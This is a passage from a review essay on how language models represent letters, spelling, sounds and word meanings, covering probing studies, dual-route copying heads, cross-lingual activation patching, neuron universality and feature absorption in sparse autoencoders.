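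These hidden states come from the position where the model is about to write the next letter. A probe that finds "k" after the model has written "t o" may be detecting the model's prediction, so the result shows where the model assembles its answer, but not where it stores the spelling.

*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) probes a word's own tokens in a sentence that contains no question, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." It compares the probes with predictors given only features such as the word's length and which letters it contains. In all 16 open models tested, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the probes identified the word's first letter, last letter and most frequent letter more accurately than these predictors did. Roughly 70% of this advantage was already present in the embeddings.

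That seems to contradict Hiraoka and Inui, who found little information about letters after the first. The discrepancy may arise because many of Acharya and colleagues' words have several tokens, and the same last token can occur in both training and test words. A probe could then memorise that "ing" ends in "g" without detecting any general representation of last letters. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the training and test sets share neither words nor tokens.

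When the prompt did ask for the last letter, more information about it appeared at the end of the question, in the second half of the network. This increase was greater in larger models. In the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, the probe's advantage was 26 percentage points at the end of the question and 31 at the word itself. In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, it was 43 points at the end and 34 at the word. About 70% of the effect depended on asking for the last letter in particular, while a different question about the word's characters contributed only 8%. A word's length was not readable from its tokens, but became readable when the prompt asked for it. Larger models therefore seem better at working out letters when asked, but Acharya and colleagues didn't change any hidden states, so they can't say what the late layers are doing.

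There is causal evidence that GPT-J represents a token's first letter. *Mapping the semantic void* describes 26 directions in GPT-J's embedding space, one per letter. The direction closest to a token's embedding gives the right first letter 98% of the time, and subtracting it from the embedding reliably changes GPT-J's answer about the letter. The representation of "starts with L" therefore covers many different tokens and affects what the model does.

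### Counting, editing and reversing

A model that has the concept LETTER R should be able to use it to do more than spell words correctly. Someone who can spell "strawberry" can usually also count its r's or spell it backwards. These tasks test whether a model can recombine what it knows about letters.

Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, tried giving a model the letters directly. They note that GPT-4's vocabulary contains "apple" 11 times, with different capitals, spaces and punctuation, and a model has to learn the spelling anew for each entry. Their replacement for the usual embedding is

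$$e_{\text{bee}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(e_{\text{tok}} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \tilde{e}_{b_i}\right)$$

where $e_{\text{tok}}$ is the ordinary embedding, $\tilde{e}_{b_i}$ is a learned vector for the token's $i$-th byte, rotated to mark its position, and $\alpha$ keeps the two parts the same size. The same byte has the same learned vector in every token, so the design builds in a simple kind of letter category.

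With about 800 million parameters, the new model counted letters correctly 27.4% of the time, up from 12.6%, and named the letter at a given position 16.2% of the time, up from 10.3%. Neither model reversed a single word, and both kept writing the word forwards. Access to the letters evidently helps, but a model also has to learn what to do with them. (The change improved ordinary language modelling too, by as much as 8% more training computation would.)

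Models that read and write single bytes do much better. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares byte and subword models on CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and word manipulation. The subword model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 80.8%, while a byte model with 200 million scored 99.2%. These tasks are therefore easy for a small model that handles letters one at a time, and the subword model's errors come largely from how it reads and writes text.

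Recent open models show the same uneven pattern. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Several were almost perfect at judging whether a string contains a given letter. But when the models had to count the single-letter edits needed to turn one string into another, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B got 89% right and no other model did better than 43%. With reasoning switched off and no examples, the models gave the correct length of 97.7% of one-token English words but only 46.2% of words with six or more tokens.

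Words with more tokens are also longer, which makes counting harder for anyone, but length isn't the whole explanation. English words and random strings differed significantly in 25 comparisons, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them. Tokenizers cut random strings into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters compared with 3.2 for English, so fewer letters are hidden inside each token. The same word can also be harder for one model than for another. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that Claude's tokenizer splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens and Gemini's into five.

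For the leading chatbots, the public evidence is mostly anecdotal. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could now count the r's in "strawberry", but TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) reported that users soon found it miscounted those in "cranberry". When TechRadar's reporter tried GPT-5.5, it correctly counted three r's in "strawberry" but only two in "cranberry", which also has three. A model with a general ability to count letters should do about equally well on both words. In Opper's *How many r are in strawberry*, a software company's comparison of chatbots, Claude Fable 5 spelled the word out and then counted correctly. Spelling the word first turns each letinto a separate token, so a correct count made this way is little evidence of what the model knew from the original tokens.

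Models can miscount letters even after spelling a word correctly. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode spells "seventeen" correctly but insists that it has three e's instead of four. OpenAI said that the voice mode was using an older model than GPT-6. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) suggests one possible cause. Models given text as single letters rebuild representations of the words in their early layers and rely on those instead of reasoning over the letters. This helps them understand the text but could interfere with counting.

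### The letters readers use

Skilled readers have representations of letters that stay the same across size, font and case, which psychologists call abstract letter identities. The standard evidence comes from masked priming, where a lower-case word appears too briefly for people to notice, followed by a target in capitals. *Visual similarity effects on masked priming* recounts how Bowers, Vigliocco and Haan compared pairs that look alike, such as "kiss" and "KISS", with pairs that don't, such as "edge" and "EDGE". Both kinds of prime helped about equally, so the benefit can't come from the letters' shapes.

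Brain imaging also supports this. In *Letter representations in writing*, people wrote the same letter three times, then wrote either a different letter or the same letter in the other case. One region on the left side of the brain responded more strongly when the letter changed, as from "t" to "P", than when only its case changed, as from "q" to "Q".

Readers also seem to represent a letter's identity separately from its position. A prime that swaps two of the target's letters still speeds up recognition of the target, and *Are letter identity and letter order encoding functionally separable?* found that the benefit was about the same whether or not the swapped letters looked alike. This fits models of reading in which people first identify letters abstractly and then encode their order.

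Readers' letters are not perfectly abstract, though, and having an abstract category for a letter doesn't require discarding all other information about it. German nouns always begin with a capital, and Wimmer, Ludersdorfer and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Experience Shapes Orthographic Representations in the Visual Word Form Area*, found more activity in a brain area for written words when the case of the first letter was unfamiliar. *Letters, Words, Sentences, and Reading* proposes that people first recognise a letter as a capital or a small letter, then ignore the difference when identifying the word but keep it available for other purposes.

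The embeddings of language models fall short of this standard mainly in how they handle letter position. If Llama 3 combined a single representation of L with separate information about order, a probe should find an L in fifth place about as easily as one in first place, but the L in fifth place is much harder to find. The embeddings that Hiraoka and Inui probed seem instead to contain a good category of first letters and weaker associations for the rest.

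Llama's ability to spell is a better candidate for the concept LETTER L. When it spells "lemon" and "melon", it has to produce the same single-letter token at the start of one and in the middle of the other. Its behaviour therefore treats the two letters as the same, however its embeddings represent them. If it wrote "b" instead, it would be wrong about how the word is spelled. This ability does well on the unification test for single tokens in lower case. It does worse on recombination, because models that can spell a word often can't edit it or count its letters.

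None of these probes tested whether a model represents "L" and "l" as one letter. Researchers could train a probe to detect an initial "l" in lower-case tokens and try it on "LEMON" and on words that end in "l". If it worked, they could remove the direction it uses and see whether the model misspells all of these words. Positive results in both tests would be good evidence for a single category, and a negative result would favour a set of separate associations.

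Human readers cope better with disordered letters than their reliance on letter order would suggest, while typing errors still impair strong models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard errors in the prompt lowered GPT-5.4's scores by an average of 9 percentage points across several benchmarks, and by about 15 points with extended reasoning.

### Sounds in models that cannot hear

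Letters and sounds are separate categories. *The Nature of Abstract Orthographic Codes* observes that "c" often stands for the same sound as "K" and "k" but is a different letter, so a shared sound can't be what makes "K" and "k" the same letter. A text-only model gets even less direct evidence about sounds than about letters. It has to infer sounds from rhymes, misspellings and descriptions of pronunciation.

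Language models can apparently infer a good deal about how words sound. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) found orderly patterns in how the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct represents vowel sounds, and concluded that Llama uses an internal model of phonemes, the distinctive sounds of a language, for tasks such as rhyming. The paper also cites evidence from Anthropic researchers that Claude 3.5 Haiku has circuits for planning rhymes.

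Tokenizers can obscure sounds as well as letters. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict how many syllables a word has. On GPT-2's hidden states, the probes accounted for 93 to 98% of the variation in syllable counts for words whose tokens align with their syllables, and 68 to 74% for other words. But when every token is one syllable, a probe can get the right answer by counting tokens, so the higher figures are not good evidence that GPT-2 represents syllables. Probes for pronunciation accounted for at most 23% of the variation, even in aligned words.

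Rhymes with different spellings would be a fairer test. "Blue", "shoe" and "through" share a vowel sound but very little spelling, while "though" looks like "through" but doesn't rhyme with it. If a unit responded to the first three words and not to "though", and changing the unit altered which rhymes the model produced, it would be a good candidate for a concept of a sound.

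## How written form and meaning are kept apart inside a model

Once a model has joined "w", "ax" and "wing" into "waxwing", the hidden state at the last piece can carry information about both the letters and the bird. Some tasks need only one of these. You can copy a word in a language you don't know by following its letters, but you need its meaning to translate it. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that language models use largely different attention heads for copying and translating.

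### Two ways to copy a word

Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated sequences, for example by predicting C after A B C A B. They rely on a head in an earlier layer that adds to each position information about the token before it. If "ax" follows "w", the position of "ax" then contains information about "w". When "w" appears again, an induction head attends to that position and makes "ax" more likely as the next token. This works just as well for random tokens as for words.

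Copying one token at a time is less useful for translation, because a French phrase for potatoes may take four tokens and the English word only two. Feucht and colleagues therefore looked for attention heads that copy a whole word at once. They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

Their prompts contained a run of random tokens followed by a name or word such as "waxwing", and then the same random tokens again, so that "waxwing" was due next. In a corrupted version they replaced the first half with other random tokens, which left nothing to copy. They then recorded one head's output at the last random token of the intact prompt and patched it into the corrupted one. The head's concept copying score is the average of

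$$P(c_2 \mid \text{patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})$$

over 1,024 names, where $c_2$ is the second token of the name, here "ax". At the patched position the model should be predicting "w", and "ax" comes a step later. If the patch still makes "ax" more likely, the head has probably passed on information about the whole word. For the token copying score, Feucht and colleagues replaced the word with more random tokens and measured the probability of the very next one.

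A head might also copy several tokens at a time whether or not they form a word. Some heads made the second of two random tokens more likely, but the largest of these effects were at most a third the size of the largest effects for names. All the effects were small. Even the top concept head in Llama 2, which scored about ten times higher than the next one, scored only 0.0011, or about a tenth of a percentage point. Scores this low are more useful for ranking heads than for showing what any one head does.

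The heads' attention is also consistent with this division. When Llama 2 is about to copy "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane", where the model could already have combined the pieces. However, Llama 2's third-ranked token head also attends to the ends of words, so it may copy the next item, whatever its size.

### Removing each set of heads

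Feucht and colleagues then ablated the top heads of each kind by replacing each head's output with its average. They tested the models by giving them a list of ten items and a second list to complete, such as ten French words and their English translations. The table shows the results for Llama 2.

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little affected |
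| Copying English words | Little affected | Little affected |
| Capitalising English words | Little affected | Little affected |
| Translations, synonyms, antonyms | Little affected | Much worse |

The first and last rows matter most because they show that each ablation harms the task that the other spares. This is good evidence that the two sets of heads have different functions. If removing the token heads had hurt only the harder tasks, the damage might have been general.

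Removing the top 32 token heads also made models paraphrase. When Llama 2 was due to repeat a sentence from a novel that had already appeared twice in its input, it changed "in many cases" to "many times" and left out a phrase, but kept most of the sense. Llama 3 rewrote a Python loop as a one-line expression that did the same thing. Llama 2 rewrote the loop in a similar way, but incorrectly. Feucht and colleagues chose to remove 32 heads because this produced paraphrasing without stopping the copying altogether, so the examples show what can happen when that many heads are removed.

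The other models separate the two jobs less cleanly. Llama 3 seems to use both kinds of head to capitalise words. Removing OLMo 2's concept heads also made it worse at copying random tokens, and more of its top heads appear in both rankings. The separation is weakest in Pythia, where removing the token heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms too. Its paraphrases were also poor until Feucht and colleagues reduced the number of heads they removed to 16. They have no good explanation, but they note that Pythia trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the others on at least 2 trillion, so its two kinds of head may not have fully separated. This is plausible because some of OLMo 2's concept heads started out in training as token heads.

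Removing Llama 2's concept heads harmed translation less for French words that are a single token than for words split into several, perhaps because a head that copies one token can then copy the whole word.

Ranking heads one by one can also miss parts of a route. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested this in GPT-2 small, where five heads stand out as induction heads. These five account for 60.8% of the model's ability to copy repeated random tokens, but a group of 30 heads that includes them accounts for 94.7%. Removing just one of the other 25 heads usually changes almost nothing.

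Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in a different task in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*. Models had to choose a pronoun for a technician after a text that referred to the technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she". One route retrieved the pronoun tied to the occupation, and another repeated the most recent pronoun. The first was concentrated in a few attention heads, while the second was spread out. Trinley and colleagues call the first route concept-level, but it also carried stereotypes about which pronoun suits a technician, so it isn't obviously the same as copying a word's meaning.

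### The comparison with deep dyslexia

Feucht and colleagues take the idea of two routes from psychology. According to dual-route theories of reading, people can convert letters into sounds piece by piece or go directly from a whole written word to its meaning. In deep dyslexia, the first route is damaged. In 1966, John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described a patient who, after a brain injury, read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school". Llama 2 without its token heads makes the same kind of mistake when it paraphrases.

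The analogy is helpful but loose. Tokens are often whole words, and the token heads copy them without converting them into sound. The patient also got single words wrong, whereas Llama 2 could still copy English words from a list. Either its concept heads pass on enough information to identify the exact word, or enough token heads remained to help. The first possibility would mean that the meaning route carries some information about form.

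Not all networks have this division. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) trained a network to repeat words and then removed units one at a time. Most removals affected the processing of whole words and of their parts to a similar degree, with no clear double dissociation between the two. That network was much smaller than Llama 2 and did a different task, so this finding doesn't contradict the Llama 2 result. But it does show that a two-route theory of human reading is a weak reason to expect two routes in a network.

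### Filtering hidden states

The same heads can be used to sort the information in a hidden state. Each head has two matrices that decide what it passes on. $V$ reads a short list of numbers from the hidden state, and $O$ turns that list back into a full-sized one. Anything that $V$ ignores cannot get through. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up these products for the 80 top concept heads in Llama 2 to make a filter:

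$$L = \sum_{h} O_h V_h$$

Multiplying a hidden state by $L$ gives roughly what those heads would copy from it. The token heads give a second filter in the same way. Neither filter is trained on labelled examples, so neither can learn the answers from them, as a flexible probe might.

They tested the filters with a well-known kind of arithmetic on word vectors. If the difference between Athens and Greece is the relation between a capital and its country, then Athens minus Greece plus China should land near Beijing. With a filter, the calculation is

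$$L\,h_{\text{Athens}} - L\,h_{\text{Greece}} + L\,h_{\text{China}} \approx L\,h_{\text{Beijing}}$$

where each $h$ is the hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "She travelled to Athens". The nearest word was the right one 80% of the time with the concept filter and 47% of the time with the raw hidden states. A likely reason is that the raw sum also contains what is left over from the spellings of "Athens", "Greece" and "China", which has nothing to do with Beijing. The test was easier than it sounds, because the candidates were only the other words in the same task.

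The token filter did better on relations of form. With it, "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" gives "dancing". Feucht and colleagues also report that it works much better than raw hidden states for finding a word's first letter. However, they doubt that this arithmetic suits such relations, because many words share a first letter.

Noun plurals work with both filters because "cows" differs from "cow" in meaning (more than one animal) and in form (the added "s"). Changing "search" to "searches" works only with the token filter, because the ending marks grammatical agreement and adds little to the verb's meaning. A similar change in spelling can therefore belong to one route or both, depending on how much it changes the meaning.

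However, neither filter beat the sum of all the model's heads at turning adjectives into adverbs, comparatives or superlatives. Sums for endings such as "ing" were less accurate than those for capitals, and the nearest word was often one of the words in the sum. Both filters use all 4,096 dimensions of the hidden state to some extent, so they don't strictly remove anything. But keeping only the 256 strongest directions did no harm, so the useful information takes up a small part of the space.

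### One meaning in several languages

If the concept heads carry meanings, their output should be much the same for "child" and the Spanish "niño". To test this, Feucht and colleagues had Llama 2 translate "niño" from Spanish into Italian, and patched the output of its concept heads into a prompt that translated another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child", so the patch changed the meaning but not the output language.

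A third set, called function vector heads, had the opposite effect in one case. Patching them from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made Llama 2 translate the German word into English instead of Russian. The same patch from Spanish–Italian into Japanese–Chinese did not change the output language, so this effect depends on the languages. Translation evidently needs both kinds of head, one to carry the meaning and the other to set the output language.

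Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, had already found this separation in whole hidden states. One of their prompts asked Llama 2 to translate "book" from German into Italian, and another asked it to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the end of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. In the early layers, the answer was still the Chinese for "lemon". From about layer 12 it was "limone", the Italian for "lemon", and in later layers it was "libro", the Italian for "book". So the hidden state at that position encoded the output language at an earlier layer than the word's meaning.

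Despite these results, the model could still have had a separate concept of a book in each language. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the hidden states for "book" from five pairs of languages and patched the average into the French–Chinese prompt. If the model could not represent the meaning separately from the language, averaging should have blurred the meaning. But the averaged patch made the Chinese word for "book" more likely than a patch from a single pair did. Averaging over different prompts in one pair of languages did not produce this improvement. The improvement from averaging across language pairs also appeared in six other models.

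Part of the improvement may come from resolving ambiguity. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, ran this experiment at 26 stages of EuroLLM-1.7B's training and had native speakers check the answers. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado, and the model translated it as "avocado". With the averaged hidden state, it wrote "attorney", because the other languages use different words for the two. This weakens the gain as evidence of better translation, but supports the idea that the average represents a meaning that the French spelling leaves ambiguous. The shared representations appeared early in training. They worked less well for rare words and for output languages with less training text.

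Both studies used simple nouns. Dumas and colleagues mention the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, as a word that might behave differently, since most languages have no equivalent.

### Why the shared meanings lean towards English

A representation that several languages share may still be closer to one of them. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens, which converts hidden states from earlier layers into token scores, a step the model normally applies only after its last layer. When Llama 2 translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers gave the English "flower", and the Chinese word replaced it only near the end. English makes up 89.7% of Llama 2's training text. Wendler and colleagues think the model works in a space of concepts that lies closer to English words than to those of other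 languages, rather than literally translating into English first.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found the same tendency in models writing whole sentences. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while words like "the" and "of" mostly did not. For Mandarin, the share of words that appeared in English first was 71% in Gemma 2 27B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which was trained on more languages. They also steered models towards topics such as animals, and directions computed from English text worked better than those computed from text in the language the model was writing, which is hard to explain if the representations are neutral between languages.

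But a model can share features across languages without being trained on English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained a small model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese and no English. Features in its middle layers responded most evenly across languages, while those in the first and last layers were more specific to one language, as in their models whose training included English. English probably dominates in Llama 2 because most of the training text is in English.

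The languages a model learns can also alter its concepts. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained only on English with models trained on English and a second language. Learning the second language changed how English concepts such as "wedding dress" were related to others, and this change was larger than the difference between two English-only models. So a model may use one representation for a word and its translation, yet have a slightly different concept from a model that never learned the second language.

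The amount of sharing is hard to measure. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, applied four measures to 21 models and found that the results conflicted. One measure gave the same score of 0.03 to the multilingual XGLM 4.5B and to OPT 6.7B, which learned almost only English, although XGLM was much better at applying what it learned in English to other languages. Hidden states tend to crowd into a narrow part of the space, which distorts such comparisons. Holmström and colleagues also note that researchers have since questioned the logit lens and the idea that models work through English. The patching experiments are more convincing on this point because they change what the model writes.

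### Whether the first route carries concepts too

Feucht and colleagues use "concept" only for the second route. That usage suits concepts of meaning, but the first route is the obvious place to look for concepts of form.

Copying random tokens is poor evidence for form concepts, because the model only has to repeat a vocabulary entry. "Lemon" and "lemon" are different entries, so a head that copied entries exactly would treat them as unrelated, although a reader would recognize them as the same word. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found that models with a separate copying component developed only 4 induction heads in one test, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and copied better. If an added mechanism can replace most of these heads, much of what they do probably doesn't require a category of letters or spellings.

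The token filter is better evidence. To get from "dance" to "dancing", it has to pick up something that "dancing" shares with "coding", so the token heads must read more from a hidden state than which entry it came from. But if the tokenizer makes "ing" the last piece of both words, the two hidden states start from the same embedding, which could be a simple explanation for what they share.

Capitalising made-up words would be a more decisive test. The prompt would pair "blick" with "BLICK" and "dax" with "DAX", then give the model a new made-up word to capitalise. The two forms usually share no tokens, so exact copying wouldn't help, and the words would have no meaning for the concept heads to carry. If the model succeeded with the token heads but failed without them, those heads would be using a category that covers both "b" and "B". In the existing experiments, Llama 2 could still capitalise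 words after losing either set of heads, but these were real English words, so it could have relied on their meaning.

A second test could use lists of words with something in common. In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) gave five small models four examples of a category such as birds, which made other birds more likely to come next. Researchers could do the same with "lemon", "lamp", "lizard" and "ladder", and remove each set of heads in turn. If removing the token heads stopped a model from continuing with L-words but not with birds, the first route would be carrying something close to "starts with L". If removing neither set had that effect, the token heads would look more like a device for repeating text, and the model's knowledge of letters would have to be somewhere else.

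## Whether the same units recur across models and methods

If a unit is a stable category, researchers should find it again when they retrain the model or use a different method to look for it. Both the model and the sparse autoencoder, a second network used to extract the model's features, start training from random numbers, so either can turn out differently on a second run. A "starts with L" feature that disappears when researchers retrain the model may have been an accident of that model's training. If it disappears when they retrain only the autoencoder, the instability comes from the autoencoder, because the model's hidden states haven't changed.

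### Neurons in retrained models

Researchers can study single neurons without an autoencoder. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that had the same design, tokenizer and training text but different random seeds, which set the models' starting values. They ran all five on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they then found the neuron in each of the other four whose activity correlated most strongly with it.

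With tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of the other model's neurons, and subtracted the best correlation they found that way. The result is the neuron's excess correlation:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_{j}\rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_{j}\bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

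Here $M$ is the set of four other models, $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation of neuron $i$ with neuron $j$ in model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is its correlation with mixture $j$. If a neuron's highest correlation with a single neuron averages 0.9 across the four models, and its highest correlation with a mixture averages 0.3, its excess correlation is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they admit that this threshold is not principled.

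Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in a medium-sized GPT-2 (about 1.3%) counted as universal. The share was 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in Pythia 160M. A universal neuron usually had a good match in all the other models, and its best and worst matches differed by only about 0.1 on average.

The most common kind of universal neuron responds to a single word or part of a word. Others respond to plurals, to negation, or to places in Canada. Letter neurons respond mainly to one letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one such neuron is universal, which is surprising because only about one neuron in eighty recurs at all.

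The low overall figure probably understates how much the models share. A neuron is only one possible direction in a layer, so the search would miss a feature that occupies one neuron in the first model but is spread over fifty in the second. But the conditions also made matches easy to find. All five models processed the same tokens, so some of what recurs may come from the tokenizer.

Neurons are harder to match between families of models because different tokenizers split the same text at different places. Gurnee and colleagues could still compare how neurons affect the output. In all five medium-sized GPT-2 models, neurons that make a related set of tokens, such as years, more likely become common after the halfway point of the layers. In the last layers, neurons that make such a set less likely outnumber them. The pattern was much the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9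 billion parameters. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work in which Junxuan Wang and colleagues identified corresponding autoencoder features in language models with different architectures.

### Features for first letters

First letters are a convenient test of autoencoders because anyone can check the right answer for every token. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prompted the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and had it complete the same sentence for other words. They trained a probe for each letter on the hidden states at the word, then searched hundreds of publicly available autoencoders for the feature whose direction was closest to the probe's. For most letters, one or two features clearly stood out.

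These features affect what Gemma writes. Chanin and colleagues switched off the feature for a word's real first letter and set the feature for another letter to its usual strength. With the best autoencoders, this moved much of the model's probability to the new letter on average, but for some words it moved completely and for others it did not change at all.

No autoencoder's features classified first letters as well as the probes did. When only a few features could be active at once, the letter features rarely responded to the wrong tokens but missed many of the right ones. They responded to more of both in autoencoders that allowed many active features.

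Sometimes an autoencoder had two features for one letter, which researchers call feature splitting. One autoencoder for Gemma's first layer had a feature for tokens that start with "l" and another for tokens that start with "L". Using both raised the F1 score by about 0.08, while a second feature for the letter N added almost nothing. Feature splitting does little harm as long as researchers notice it, but it leaves open whether Gemma treats "L" and "l" as one letter, since an autoencoder with fewer features might have a single one for both.

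The token "la" in the South Slavic word "naplaćuje" was among the strongest activators of the lower-case feature, even though the word starts with "n". The feature evidently tracks tokens that start with "l", wherever they occur in a word. People don't see where a tokenizer splits words, so they would have no use for that category.

### How "short" goes missing

The "starts with S" feature that fails to respond to "short" comes from this study. It is from a layer 3 autoencoder and otherwise looks like a good first-letter feature, with an F1 score of 0.81. When Gemma processes "short", a different feature that responds to "short" and "SHORT" activates instead.

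Chanin and colleagues checked whether the "short" feature had taken over the main feature's role. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it is about five times as active on "short" as the main feature is on other S-words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the hidden state. Switching it off sharply reduced Gemma's preference for S over other letters, and no other feature had nearly as large an effect. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the "short" feature, switching the feature off made no significant difference.

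Gemma's hidden state at "short" contains the "starts with S" direction, and Gemma uses it to answer, but the autoencoder's list of features leaves it out. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

The penalty on active features explains why it happens. Suppose a text contains 100 tokens that start with S, and 5 of them are "short". If the autoencoder keeps the two features separate, with each at strength 1 when active, the S feature is active 100 times and the "short" feature 5 times, for a total of 105. If the "short" feature's direction already includes the S direction, the S feature can stay off for those five tokens. The total drops to 100, and the autoencoder rebuilds every hidden state just as accurately. In general, the penalty is proportional to

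$$p_{\text{short}}\,(2-\delta) + p_{\text{other S}}$$

where the two $p$'s are the shares of positions with "short" and with other S-tokens, and $\delta$ runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for complete absorption. The penalty falls as $\delta$ rises, so training favours absorption. The same can happen to any general category with a more specific one inside it, including ANIMAL and DOG.

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues divided the number of tokens on which it occurred by the number that the probe classified correctly:

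$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{tokens with absorption}}{\text{tokens the probe gets right}}$$

They counted a token as a case of absorption only if all the main features for its first letter were inactive and one other feature clearly mattered most for the answer. That other feature also had to point slightly in the probe's direction. This test leaves out cases where a main feature is active but weaker than it should be. Even so, they found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate varied widely by letter. It was higher in autoencoders with more features and in those that allowed fewer to be active at once, so making an autoencoder larger or sparser does not solve the problem.

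### Attempts to prevent absorption

Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed one remedy in 2025, the Matryoshka autoencoder. It reconstructs each hidden state several times, first from a small group of features and then from larger groups that include the small one. A general feature such as "starts with S" is useful in the small group. If it didn't fire on "short" because a feature outside that group covered the word, the first reconstruction would be worse.

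*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder. It can assign a feature a more general parent, and the feature can then be active only when its parent is. If "short" had "starts with S" as its parent, it could no longer be active instead of "starts with S". During training, the procedure periodically assigns new parents to features that have stopped activating.

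On the small GPT-2, the tree and Matryoshka designs both had less absorption and less splitting than an ordinary autoencoder. A third design, based on the matching pursuit algorithm, had more of both. The tree did better than the Matryoshka design when the autoencoders were small, and about equally well when they were large.

The tree's rule helps only if the tree assigns the right parents, which is difficult. Cao and colleagues describe a feature for times, such as "today" and "morning", that was slightly active whenever another feature responded to "Republican" or "Democrat". A rule based on overlap alone would therefore class party names as a kind of time. The training method makes such pairs rarer but does not eliminate them, and it leaves many features that never respond to anything. Also, because researchers have built a hierarchy into the tool, finding one in its output is weak evidence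 that the model has one.

### One model, several lists of features

Absorption distorts individual features, but autoencoders of different sizes also learn different sets of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction of the hidden states, so they carried information it had missed. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had a feature for "make sure", and the one with 768 had nothing similar. Other features only repeated information the smaller autoencoder already had.

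The features of large autoencoders are often combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues showed this by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large one. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A feature for rugby included parts for sports, Ireland and words that start with R. Both features contain information about spelling, as one would expect from absorption, though someone reading the texts that activate them would see only Einstein and rugby. The parts the second autoencoder found account for only 55% of the variation in the original directions.

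Even autoencoders of the same size learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two on Pythia 160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. Each had 32,768 features. They paired the features of one autoencoder with those of the other and counted a pair as shared if the directions that detect the two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and so did the directions that write them back. Only 42% of features were shared. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, each with 131,000 features, shared 30%.

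Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so they can't all be junk. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier found that training with different seeds gave similar results. Paulo and Belrose point out that such earlier results came from smaller autoencoders of an older type, which penalises the total activity of the features. They also found that type more stable than the newer one, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features. Longer training increased the overlap, and adding features reduced it.

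### What the autoencoders disagree about

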